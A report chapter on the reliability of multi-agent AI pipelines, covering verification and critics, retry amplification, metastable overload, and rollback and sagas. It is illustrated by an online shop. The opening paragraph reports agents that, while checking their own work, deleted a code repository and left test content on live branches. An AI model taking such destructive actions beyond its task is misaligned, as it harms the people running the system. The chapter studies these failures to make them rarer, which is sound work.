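These rates are invented, but this kind of damage does occur. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that was told to verify its own work. To prepare for another test, it deleted a code repository, which also removed the mechanism that published the code. It failed a task that it had passed without the instructions. Another agent left its test content on the live branches of a repository. Both agents were checking their own work and had permission to change it. The separate critics in the same study could run checks but not alter the work, so they lacked the most direct way to introduce a fault.

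### What an orchestrator's checks achieve

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while groups with an orchestrator amplified them by a factor of 4.4. These much-quoted figures seem to show that central checking works extremely well.

The study compared five arrangements: a single agent, independent agents, agents under an orchestrator, agents that debated as equals, and a hybrid of the last two. In the independent arrangement, the system joined the outputs of three agents without comparing them. In the orchestrator arrangement, the orchestrator gave work to three agents and checked their results before combining them. The expanded version covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, with benchmarks that include financial research, web browsing, software repair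 and planning in the game Minecraft.

The number 17.2 is a "trace-level" measure that uses the tokens in each run's record to estimate how much extra computation coordination failures caused. It can't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agent already failed on about 53 per cent of tasks. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites both numbers beside a formula that defines amplification as a ratio of failure probabilities. By that formula, amplification for three agents could never exceed a factor of 3.

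Kim and colleagues also define a task-level measure, the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which they put at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give 1.18 for independent agents (63.0% ÷ 53.4%) and 1.01 for the centralized group (53.7% ÷ 53.4%). On average, then, an orchestrator only reduced a group's failure rate to about that of a single agent.

The study's trace-level numbers are the same as in an earlier version with 180 combinations, and the study applies them as constants to every benchmark. These numbers did not significantly predict success once the analysis controlled for other features of the groups (p = 0.658).

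Groups with some form of checking made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average. The reduction was largest in finance, at 31.4 per cent, which the study attributes to structured numbers being easier to verify. Agents under an orchestrator left out necessary context in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for the baseline, and contradicted themselves less often. They had coordination failures, such as misread messages, in 1.8 per cent of cases, compared with 12.4 per cent in the hybrid groups, which had the most connections.

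Coordination raised the number of turns per task from 7.2 for a single agent to 27.7 for the centralized groups, which achieved about a third as many successes per token. The groups raised the success rate on finance tasks from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, but lowered it from 56.8 to 28.2 per cent in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. The study's most robust finding is that extra agents help less once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. The break-even formula implies something similar, since a good agent leaves fewer faults to catch.

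The study is a poor test of verifiers alone, because its orchestrators also divided up the work and combined the results. The budgets may also not have been equal. The main text describes them as matched, but in an appendix the limit is 10 iterations for a single agent and 45 for the centralized agents (three agents, three iterations each, five rounds), not counting the orchestrator.

### Verification failures in failed runs

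Records of failed runs show how often checking is missing or wrong. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven multi-agent frameworks with the help of six expert annotators. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) sorts 14 kinds of failure into three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the taxonomy now covers 1,642 run records, and that a language model assigned the labels used to calculate the overall shares of failures.

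A summary by futureagi in *why do multi agent llm systems fail* attributes 23.5 per cent of the failures to verification. Agents stopped too early in 6.2 per cent, checked incompletely or not at all in 8.2 per cent, and checked incorrectly in 9.1 per cent. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 21.3 per cent for the whole category, apparently from an earlier version with just over 200 records.

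futureagi concludes that roughly one failure in four happens because a system did not check its work properly. That is too strong, because a bad check does harm only if something else has already gone wrong, and stopping too early is a different fault. Incorrect checks were also slightly more common than missing or incomplete ones. Simply adding a verifier would not help in those cases, because the system already had a check and it gave the wrong answer.

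The frameworks failed on 41 to 86.7 per cent of their tasks, but they can't be ranked by these rates because they ran on different benchmarks, as Buteau notes in *multi agent systems fail like organizations*.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 per cent. The paper concludes that bad verification strongly predicts failure, but the link is partly true by definition, since a run in which a check approves a wrong final answer counts as both failed and incorrectly verified. More surprisingly, half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs contained an incorrect check, so either something later corrected the error or it did not affect the result.

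### Adding a critic at a similar cost

A critic's extra computation costs money, and the original agent might have done just as well with the same extra money. Zhang and colleagues measured this cost but did not hold it fixed. They tried 17 ways of organising checks with seven coding models, using about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). Each separate critic was a fairly cheap model that started with a fresh context and could run its own tests.

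| Design | Change on Terminal-Bench (points) | Relative cost | Change on SWE-bench (points) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions to check | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Automatic rejection at the end | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

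On SWE-bench, critics raised accuracy while adding at most 4 per cent to the cost, so higher spending can hardly explain the gain. This is good evidence that a well-designed critic helps coding agents, though a comparison with the original agent given the same extra money for another attempt would make it stronger. The gains are averages, and accuracy fell in 5 of the 56 combinations of model, critic design and benchmark. With so few tasks, some of the small changes are probably due to chance.

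Automatic rejection gives a rough idea of what needless rejections do. The software stopped the agent from finishing and told it to keep working, without a separate judgement of the work. In one version, agents then changed files in 86 to 96 per cent of the runs where this happened. Average accuracy still rose, so the agents fixed more than they broke, and the main drawback was that runs cost roughly 50 to 75 per cent more. However, some models did worse, including one that lost 4.8 points on Terminal-Bench.

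Additional rounds of review brought diminishing gains. Accuracy on Terminal-Bench was 62.7 per cent with one round and one critic, 65.6 per cent with two rounds and 66.1 per cent with four. *CAST* (2026) similarly found that extra checking used more tokens without steadily improving reliability, and that the best amount of checking depended on how the working agent responded to criticism.

Experiments that match budgets more closely answer slightly different questions:

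- *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) used verifiers to check practice websites built for training agents. With nearly the same number of tokens, coordinated verifiers produced feasible tasks 87.4 per cent of the time, compared with 70.4 per cent for a single verifier. The comparison shows that organisation matters, but it does not include a version without verifiers.
- *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compared a division of tax work among agents with a single agent on a matched token budget. The divided version scored 6.5 points higher, but with a sample of only 40 the pilot could not rule out the budget as the explanation.
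- *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) checked lessons before agents stored them in memory, where a false one could affect many later tasks. Success rose from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent. The paper does not show that these two versions used equal numbers of tokens.

### Barrier or false authority

The coding results support the view that a verifier is a barrier. The opposing view rests on Sagan's warning that people relax when they think somebody else will catch a problem. A verifier's approval can have a similar effect on agents if later stages treat it as proof. Xie and colleagues found that false claims spread much further when they looked official. A false claim that a verifier has approved might therefore spread further than an unchecked one, though their experiment did not test approvals.

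Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how many errors the displaced checks would have caught. Suppose the shop's coding agent would open the documentation often enough to catch half of all wrong notes, but stops doing so once a verifier approves them. A verifier that catches 80 per cent of wrong notes still helps, because it lets through 20 per cent instead of 50, but one that catches only 40 per cent makes matters worse, because it lets through 60. If the coding agent kept checking as before, and its misses were independent of the verifier's, only 30 per cent of wrong notes would get past both, even with the weaker verifier.

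Individual cases show how misplaced confidence can develop. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* includes agents that file a result based on corroboration nobody has checked. In one forecast described in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later stages of a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found substantial evidence. In another, agents that criticised each other's answers abandoned a minority view. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that superficial monitoring can make an unreliable system look trustworthy. None of these sources shows how often this happens in working pipelines.

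A verifier is most likely to act as a barrier when it has evidence that did not come from the agent it is checking, when it can block work but not alter it, and when the stage it checks fails often enough to justify the needless rejections. Its approval should list what it checked, so later agents can identify what remains unverified. False authority is the greater danger when a verifier only reads text, uses the same sources as the agent or misses the same kinds of errors, and issues a bare "pass" that replaces other checks.

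Even good verifiers at every stage can miss a fault that appears only when the stages run together. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. Wu's audits similarly missed combinations that nobody had imagined. In the shop, a verifier with the current documentation would catch the wrong note and prevent the coincidence that led to the 20-cent sales, but one that saw only the test results would approve the release. A real order placed through the finished checkout would still reveal a wrong price, whatever its cause.

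## Slack and the pressure to remove it

Placing a real order before each release would take the online shop a few minutes. Those minutes are slack, which means spare time, capacity, money or attention that lets a system absorb a fault. Each form absorbs a different kind of fault, so a pipeline with plenty of one form can still be short of another.

| Form of slack | Fault it absorbs | Example in the shop's pipeline |
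|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | A wrong result that somebody notices late | An hour between the tests and the release |
| Spare capacity | A burst of requests, or the loss of a server | A practice server that is idle half the time |
| Token budget | A failed attempt | Enough budget to write the change twice |
| Alternative tools | The loss of a tool or supplier | A second way to check the sums |
| Unhurried reviewers | A fault that no test looks for | A programmer with time to open the documentation |

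Woods (2025) calls this kind of reserve "capacity for maneuver" in *Risks Out-of-Control* and argues that agents should adapt as they approach saturation, while they still have some left.

### Queues near full capacity

Waits grow slowly at first as a server gets busier, then very fast. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random at one server and take varying times to serve. The average wait before service begins is:

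*mean wait = service time × u / (1 − u)*

Here *u* is utilization, the share of time the server is busy. The mean wait is 1 service time at 50 per cent utilization, 9 at 90 per cent and 19 at 95 per cent. If the shop's practice server takes 10 seconds to process a trial order, the average order waits 10 seconds at 50 per cent utilization and more than three minutes at 95 per cent. Going from 90 to 95 per cent lets the server do about 6 per cent more work but more than doubles the wait, because the server has only half as much idle time to clear a backlog.

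The formula assumes that every request eventually finishes and that nobody gives up. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a guide for engineers, gives an example of how quickly hung requests can use up spare capacity. A service can handle 1,000 requests at once and normally has only 100 in progress. Then 5 per cent of requests start to hang, and each occupies a place for 100 seconds before timing out. The hung requests alone would need 5,000 places, so the service can answer fewer than 20 per cent of all requests. Shortening the time limit would have helped more than adding capacity.

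### How retries multiply

A program that gets no answer usually tries again. This works well for a brief, random fault, but retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. Suppose the practice server stops answering and four layers of the shop's pipeline each make up to three attempts:

1. The orchestrator assigns the job up to three times.
2. Each time, the coding agent runs the tests up to three times.
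3. Each test run places a failed order up to three times.
4. For each order, the network software sends the request up to three times.

If each of four layers tries a request up to three times, one job can send 3⁴, or 81, requests to a server that is already in trouble. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives a figure of 243 for five layers and recommends retrying at only one layer in most cases.

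The pipeline reaches 81 requests per job only if every request fails. If requests fail independently and nothing else goes wrong, the average is about 1.05 requests per job when 5 per cent of them fail, 2 when half fail, 10 when 90 per cent fail and 56 when 99 per cent fail. Retries therefore add very few requests in normal operation but many during an outage.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reports that about 5 per cent of requests to AI models fail in production and that capacity limits cause nearly 60 per cent of those failures. Retrying a request that failed for this reason adds demand when capacity has already run out.

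Agent software stacks its retries. The framework in *LongSearchEval* (2026), which tests web search, has a retry setting of 5 for model requests and allows up to three attempts to recover a malformed response, two attempts at a failed batch and three automatic resumptions. If these limits were fully nested and each counted every attempt, they would allow 90 calls. The framework does not automatically retry web tools, so the agent sees the error and can decide what to do.

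Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, simulated a chain of five services. When three of them were failing 60 per cent of requests, allowing three retries lowered the overall success rate from 55.4 to 41.5 per cent. Their formula gave an upper limit of ten times the normal load, but the simulated load peaked at only 1.34 times normal, mainly because full queues rejected requests. The retries still did harm because they took places in the queue from new requests. Not retrying did best in all three scenarios. However, at least one service failed half or more of its requests at the worst point of each scenario, so the results are weak evidence about the occasional faults that retries are meant for.

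*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) describes a further difficulty for agents. A failed attempt stays in the agent's context, so the next attempt does not start fresh. According to *ChromaFlow* (2026), repeated timeouts can also push an agent into giving a final answer it has not properly checked.

Overload can therefore produce a false result. In the shop, 81 requests per job could keep the practice server down, and the test tool would then fall back on the saved replies that let the wrong price through.

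### Overload that outlasts its cause

A metastable failure is an overload that continues after its original cause is gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Some interference cuts its capacity to 600, requests time out, and clients send them again, which doubles the load to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so the timeouts and retries continue.

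Huang and colleagues attribute 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to metastable failures. In the October 2025 outage, EC2 similarly stayed overloaded after the database was working again. *Analyzing metastable failures*, by Amazon employees, describes such failures as rare because ordinary safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of faults in the public cloud.

Researchers have now produced these failures in servers that run language models. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) sent calls to a server at 60 per cent of its capacity, raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then returned it to 60 per cent. Clients gave up on each attempt after 120 seconds. The server recovered within nine minutes without retries, but when clients could retry three times, it answered none of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the burst, even though each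 call had 14 minutes to get an answer. Clients were making four attempts per call, which raised the load from 60 to 240 per cent of capacity.

A burst of 1.5 times capacity did no lasting damage. It left a backlog that the server could clear in about 54 seconds, well within the clients' time limit, whereas the backlog from the larger burst would take about three minutes to clear.

Agents can cause the same kind of failure without any retries. An agent sends its whole conversation to the model at each step, and the server saves work by caching what it has already processed. If the server slows down, more conversations are open at once and the cache can no longer hold them all. The server then has to process each one from the beginning, which slows it further.

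Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, tested this with 12 pairs of 90-minute runs. Both runs in a pair received the same conversations at the same times, but one also received five minutes of extra traffic. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst slowed down and stayed slow to the end. In two pairs both runs slowed this way, and in one pair neither did. The share of text that the server could reuse typically fell from 95 to about 12 per cent.

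The normal load in these runs was about 70 per cent of what the server could handle with a working cache. Without one, the same load was roughly 270 per cent of capacity (0.035 conversations arriving per second, against about 0.013 completed). The queueing formula would not have predicted this, because it treats the service time as fixed. Google distinguishes a cache that only makes a service faster from one that the service needs to handle its load. An operator can turn the first kind into the second just by accepting more traffic.

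Ordinary monitoring may not show that the slack has gone. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a server that was using a twelfth of its capacity for processing incoming text. Its queues and memory also looked comfortable. They then doubled arrivals for ten minutes. Over the next hour, the server's useful output was 17 sessions an hour, compared with 138 in a run without the surge. Increasing arrivals by a third caused no lasting harm.

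All three experiments used small test systems and mostly artificial or replayed traffic. They show that agent servers can get stuck in this way, but not how often commercial ones do.

### Breaking the loop

Engineers have several standard ways to interrupt this kind of feedback:

- With backoff, a client waits longer after each failed attempt. Adding a random delay, called jitter, keeps clients from all returning at the same moment.
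- A rate limit caps the number of calls in a given period. A retry budget is a rate limit that applies only to retries.
- A circuit breaker stops all calls to a service for a while once too many of them fail.

Backoff is the most familiar remedy, but it was not enough in these tests. The retries in Mehan and Saluja's simulation used backoff and jitter but still lowered the success rate. Zhang and Wang's clients waited up to three seconds before retrying, which made little difference when the queue was two minutes long. Many programs do less than this. Among 113 retry settings that Mehan and Saluja found in popular Python projects, 31 per cent retried immediately and only one used a random delay.

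A circuit breaker did better in the simulation and kept the extra load to 3 per cent or less. But Amazon is wary of circuit breakers because they switch a system between two modes, which is hard to test and can delay recovery. It prefers to give each client a stock of retries that refills at a fixed rate.

Zhang and Wang compared how several controls affected the calls that arrived during the burst. The figures below are for one of their three models.

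| Control | Service recovered | Burst calls answered within 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% |
| Server queue limited to 100 calls | Yes | 41% |
| Shorter queue, newest calls first | Yes | 93–94% |
| Retries joined to the original call's work | Yes | 100%, nearly half of them late |

A control can therefore restore the service and still leave many of the people who were waiting without an answer. Whether a late answer is better than none depends on the job. An agent that can't finish without an answer needs one even if it is late, while a customer at a checkout may already have left.

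Cancelling work for clients that had stopped waiting never restored service on its own while clients kept retrying. A typical retry reached the front of the queue with less than half a second left before its time limit, so the server started the work and then dropped it.

Cancellation also stopped the most successful control in the table from working. When the server cancelled abandoned work immediately, retries had no running work to join, and service did not recover. Each control was sensible on its own, but together they failed in much the way Perrow describes. In this case, a little slack fixed the problem: waiting ten seconds before cancelling kept the two controls from interfering with each other.

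Limiting new work may come too late if work already accepted keeps the server overloaded. In Huang and Liu's experiments, admitting new conversations more slowly rescued only one of seven stuck runs, while pausing conversations already in progress rescued every run within six minutes. Lu and colleagues similarly restored service within two minutes by ending the sessions left over from a burst. Besides a limit on new work, an operator needs the authority and tools to pause agents mid-task.

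### Optimizations that use up slack

Developers rarely set out to remove a safeguard. They usually want to make a pipeline faster, and waiting is the easiest thing to cut.

**Parallel tool calls** run at the same time, so two ten-second calls take ten seconds instead of twenty, but neither can use what the other finds. If the shop's coding agent starts editing while the research agent is still reading, the coding agent has to guess whether amounts are in dollars or cents. Parallel calls also reach a shared service all at once.

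Acting before a check has finished saves the time the check takes whenever the work passes. Suppose the shop releases its code while the tests are still running, which saves ten minutes. If 5 per cent of releases fail the tests and each takes two hours to undo, undoing failures takes an average of six minutes per release, so the shop still saves four. This calculation leaves out the customers who bought at the wrong price before the test failed.

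Model servers do something similar when they send the next steps of a job to the processor before it is clear whether the client is still waiting. In Zhang and Wang's runs with cancellation, more than half of the prompt processing for abandoned calls was already under way when the cancellation arrived, and the server couldn't stop it. With smaller steps, that share fell to about a quarter, and the server answered 22 to 24 per cent of the calls that arrived after the burst, up from 13 to 16 per cent, but it still didn't recover.

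The message screen that Xie and colleagues built shows both the time saved by shorter verification and the errors it lets through. Its fastest setting took nearly a third less time per usable result than its strictest, but let the false claim survive almost twice as often. Many teams would accept that exchange for a draft that somebody will read, but in a pipeline that charges customers, it is a lot of added risk for a saving of about a minute.

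When an action times out, an agent can also save time by repeating it without checking whether it went through. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents that checked first caused substantially fewer duplicate actions and still completed most of their tasks. Measuring only task completion would miss much of this benefit.

Some services accept a key that identifies a repeated request, so that they carry out the request only once. Agents don't always use these keys correctly. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and a second, unnecessary one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the other was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other models reused the valid key every time.

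Removing approval prompts saves the most time, because a person usually takes longer to respond than an agent takes to act. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who has started a company to have agents respond first when a service fails and call a person only when they are stuck. According to the post, this should work in many cases, but in rare incidents the agents' own repairs could make matters worse before anybody joins, leaving people with a harder problem than the original.

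Aviation offers some support for that worry. Woods summarizes a study of eighteen incidents and accidents. It found that when automation compensated for another system's misbehaviour, it could lead an aircraft into states that were harder for the crew to recover from.

### Why organizations keep removing slack

Organizations pay for slack every month but benefit from it only when something goes wrong. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described organizations as working within three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push away from financial failure and staff push away from unacceptable workload, so everyday practice drifts towards the safety boundary, and nobody knows exactly where that is until the organization crosses it.

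The law of stretched systems, associated with Woods, explains why better technology does not stop the drift. People use improvements to do more work, faster, until the system is near its limit again. If a cheaper model halved the cost of reviewing code, the shop could spend the savings on a second review, but the law predicts it would make twice as many changes instead. An operator who uses server capacity freed by caching to take on new traffic does much the same. Both ideas describe a tendency but do not predict how fast a particular organization will drift.

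Measurements can speed up the drift, because a team can follow its data in good faith and still become less safe every week. Brooker (2021) notes that a team watching its daily error rate will see the rate fall when it adds retries. The same change can turn a small outage into a retry storm, and the daily error rate doesn't show this until a storm happens.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a related process the normalization of deviance, after studying the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had recorded erosion in the shuttle's booster rocket seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe. The managers who approved *Challenger*'s last launch believed it was safe.

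The shop could remove its waiting period through a similar process, cutting the hour before release to thirty minutes, then ten, then nothing, and seeing no harm each time. But if a serious fault occurs in one release in 500, the shop has an 82 per cent chance of having no serious faults in 100 releases (0.998¹⁰⁰), whether or not it waits. It would therefore learn very little from a hundred good releases about how much the hour helped.

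*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* applies Vaughan's idea to the companies that build AI models. It identifies four mechanisms:

- Commercial competition makes safety work look like delay.
- Each release without a disaster seems to confirm that the tests were good enough.
- Divisions between teams keep warnings from people with the power to act.
- Companies write and enforce most of their own safety rules.

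The paper argues that a company could complete all its safety processes and still drift. OpenAI's decision to let a test continue after the June alert fits this account, although a single misjudgement would look the same from outside.

The paper acknowledges that its evidence is mostly indirect. Its three historical cases all ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often organizations drift without a disaster. Changes in safety policies and the departure of safety staff are consistent with drift, but also with companies learning under difficult conditions. The paper proposes distinguishing the two by checking whether policy changes follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or a competitor's moves, which would suggest drift. This test could be hard to apply because a competitor's new model can also provide new information about safety.

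### When faster changes are safer

Faster work does not always mean less slack. DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, has generally found that teams that release software often also tend to have fewer failed releases and recover from them sooner. These findings rely on what teams report about themselves, and good testing may explain both the frequent releases and the better outcomes. But speed could plausibly help, because frequent releases can be smaller. If a price goes wrong after the shop releases one edit, it can check that edit first, whereas any edit in a batch of 100 could be responsible.

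This advantage depends on detecting a fault before many more changes go out. An agent that releases a small change every ten minutes makes 144 a day. If the shop compares its takings with its sales only once a day, it might have to search all of them for the fault, which is worse than searching one large release. Checking after every change would keep the search short, and the agent could still work quickly between checks.

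Small changes also need to be reversible and reasonably independent of each other. Correcting the wording on a product page meets both conditions. Changing the unit from dollars to cents meets neither, because the checkout and its tests have to use the same unit, and restoring the old code would not recover goods that customers had already bought for 20 cents.

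## Sandboxes, rollback and reversible actions

If people can undo a mistake, they don't have to catch it before it happens. When the online shop publishes a product page with the wrong wording, restoring the old page an hour later still prevents most of the harm. Perrow's university is loosely coupled partly because people can undo mistakes there. Being able to undo an action gives people some of the time that a waiting period would, without delaying the work.

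### Three kinds of action

Actions fall roughly into three classes:

- An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly. An edit to a file under version control, which keeps every earlier version, is usually reversible.
- An action is compensable if a second action can make up for it without erasing it. The shop can refund a customer it has overcharged, but the customer has still been without the money.
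- An action is irreversible if nothing can restore the earlier state or make up for its loss. Sending a confidential message to the wrong person is irreversible, and so is deleting data that has no backup.

The same action can belong to different classes in different circumstances. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: somebody has saved the whole earlier state, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A wrong price can therefore no longer be exactly reversed once a customer has paid it. *NaSh* (2025) notes that a service may allow a request to be undone only for a limited time, or may undo it without refunding the payment.

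Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use, on a finer, five-level scale. They labelled 62 per cent as having no effect on anything outside the agent and 21.5 per cent as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with help from an AI model, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 of the other tools as harder to undo than the draft had. The labels are a reasonable starting point, but a developer would have to check them against how the shop uses each tool.

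### Counting what cannot be undone

The earlier formula for the number of actions taken on a fault needs one more term:

*irreversible actions = action rate × (time to detect + time to stop) × irreversible share*

The faster pipeline in the earlier example took 300 actions before its operators stopped the fault. If 2 per cent of those actions were irreversible, 6 could not be undone. Halving either the irreversible share or the response time would reduce that to 3, and halving the share may be much easier.

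The share refers to actions the agent takes, so 21.5 per cent of available tools could account for far more or far less than 21.5 per cent of actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a similar ratio for a task and treats it as known before the agent starts. A developer can estimate it from the tools, but an agent acting on a fault may use them in unusual proportions. For example, an agent cleaning up after its own mistake may delete much more than usual.

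If 2 per cent of actions are irreversible, and each action carries that risk independently, the chance of at least one irreversible action is about 18 per cent after 10 actions and 50 per cent after 34. The other 294 actions in the example are reversible, but somebody still has to find them and undo them correctly.

### Four methods

**Isolated execution** gives the agent a sandbox, a closed environment with its own copy of the files and little or no network access. If the shop's coding agent ruins its copy of the checkout code, the shop can discard it. But the finished code has to leave the sandbox to be useful, and *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that isolation does not determine which results should leave.

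**Snapshot and restore** means recording a system's state so that its operator can later return the system to it. An agent's state includes the memory of its running programs as well as its files. If only the files are restored, a program may keep using information about files that no longer exist. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) describe *DeltaBox*, which saves and restores both together. They found that each step of a coding task changed about 12 per cent of the memory and 0.005 per cent of the files, so DeltaBox saves only the changes.

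Even an exact snapshot can preserve a fault that was present when it was taken. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a snapshot containing a document that had already failed a check. If the shop takes its snapshot after the research agent has written "dollars", restoring it brings back the incorrect note.

**Staged changes** take effect only on commit, when the system accepts a whole batch of work. Cordon writes file changes to a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if it were the real files, and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. It then checks the whole batch and either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards both. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) includes a similar rule in its definition of a transaction, which commits only if the work meets its conditions. Until the commit, a person or program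 can cancel even an action that would be irreversible once taken. Staging doesn't suit a step that needs a real answer from outside, because the agent can't receive a reply to a message still in the outbox.

**The saga pattern** lets each step take effect immediately but pairs it with a compensating step. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described it for databases in 1987. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for all completed steps, starting with the most recent, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. *SagaLLM* (2025), a planning system for groups of agents, records these dependencies in a graph and uses it to order the compensating steps.

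### A failed deployment, undone in reverse

Suppose the wrong note and the saved replies again let faulty code pass the shop's tests. This time the shop releases the code as a saga, which includes a real order. In the account settings, each shop can choose which version of the payment company's interface it uses.

| Step | Action | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close the checkout to customers | Reopen it |
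| 2 | Switch the payment account to the new version | Switch it back |
| 3 | Put the new code on the servers | Restore the old code |
| 4 | Place a real $20 order and compare the charge | Refund the order |
| 5 | Reopen the checkout | Close it |
| 6 | Email customers about the change | None |

The email comes last because the shop cannot recall it. At step 4 the charge is 20 cents instead of $20, so the release fails and the saga starts to undo it:

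1. It refunds the 20 cents, although the payment company may keep a fee.
2. It restores the old code.
3. It tries to switch the account back, but the payment company refuses because it shut down the old version that morning.
4. The only compensating step left is to reopen the checkout.

If the saga skips the failed step and continues, the old code will send 20 for a $20 order to an account that now reads amounts in cents. The shop will again sell $20 goods for 20 cents, this time because of the recovery. The old code and the new setting are each correct, but nobody has tested them together, so the partial rollback creates an unplanned interaction of the kind Perrow described.

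A safer saga would retry the failed step a few times, in case the refusal was temporary, then stop with the checkout closed and alert a person. The shop would lose sales but would not charge anybody the wrong amount. Since the old version is gone, the person would have to fix the new code instead of rolling back.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built *Atomix*, which combines compensation with staging. In their holiday-booking example, the agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car immediately, and Atomix holds the confirmation email until the whole booking is ready to commit. If the flight falls through, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email. If a compensating step fails, Atomix marks that action as "unresolved" and reports it to the operator.

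### How well the systems recover

Mohammadi and colleagues note that *GoEX* (2024) was an early argument for letting people undo agents' actions. Researchers have since built and measured several systems.

| System | Method | Recovery in its own tests | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | Snapshots of files and memory | Restored a saved state in an average of 1.86 milliseconds | 1–2% of run time, compared with 39–51% for the alternatives tested |
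| Cordon | Staged changes | Work could resume after 15 of 15 rollbacks | Tasks took 23% longer when every approval was granted |
| Atomix | Compensation, with irreversible actions held back | 57% of tasks ended cleanly when 30% of tool calls had faults | Microseconds per tool call |

The recovery figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Cordon's 15 rollbacks came from five scripted failures with no language model involved. Two ordinary Git commands for restoring files failed all 15 trials because they left untracked files in place. A more thorough Git reset passed 12 and failed only where the agent had changed file permissions. Developers who rely on version control to undo an agent's changes should therefore test what it restores.

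Atomix's 57 per cent is 17 tasks out of 30. Returning to a checkpoint and replaying the work did about as well, with 16. The two methods differed much more on irreversible actions. Mohammadi and colleagues set up 500 trials in which the work was cancelled and an email should not have been sent. Checkpoint and replay sent it in 200 trials, an ordinary saga in 400, and Atomix in none. But when the researchers labelled the email incorrectly, Atomix sent it in 300. Atomix's protection depends on correct labels, and Waghmare and Sufi's review suggests that people will often disagree about them.

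Undo can also give an agent another chance to solve a problem. Stratus, an agent that repairs failed computer services, keeps a list of its actions so that an undo agent can reverse them, according to *POLAR* (2026). In *SREGym* (2026), a test of such repair agents, Stratus running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 78.5 per cent of the problems, the highest share of any combination of agent and model tested. *SREGym* attributes this to undoing failed attempts and retrying. Stratus had the lowest success rates when it ran on a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, so retrying did little for an agent that could not find the repair.

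An agent can't decide what to undo unless it knows what it has done. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UndoBench* by letting an action take effect and then losing the reply. Two small models completed 83.5 per cent of trials normally, but when the reply was lost, they recovered in only 46.7 per cent of the trials they could otherwise complete. One method kept a local journal of the agent's actions but couldn't check the remote service. It recovered 43.9 per cent of the time, barely more than blind retrying at 42.8 per cent, because the journal couldn't show whether the last request had gone through.

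Evidence from everyday use is less encouraging. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, looked for public reports of recovery features being used in 38 agent systems and found 128. The run recovered fully in 19, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome of the other 10 was unclear. Rollback led to full recovery in only one of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint in one of 27. These are not failure rates, because most of the evidence came from a website where users report software problems, and few people report successful recoveries. AI agents did the initial classification, which Hapuarachchi then checked.

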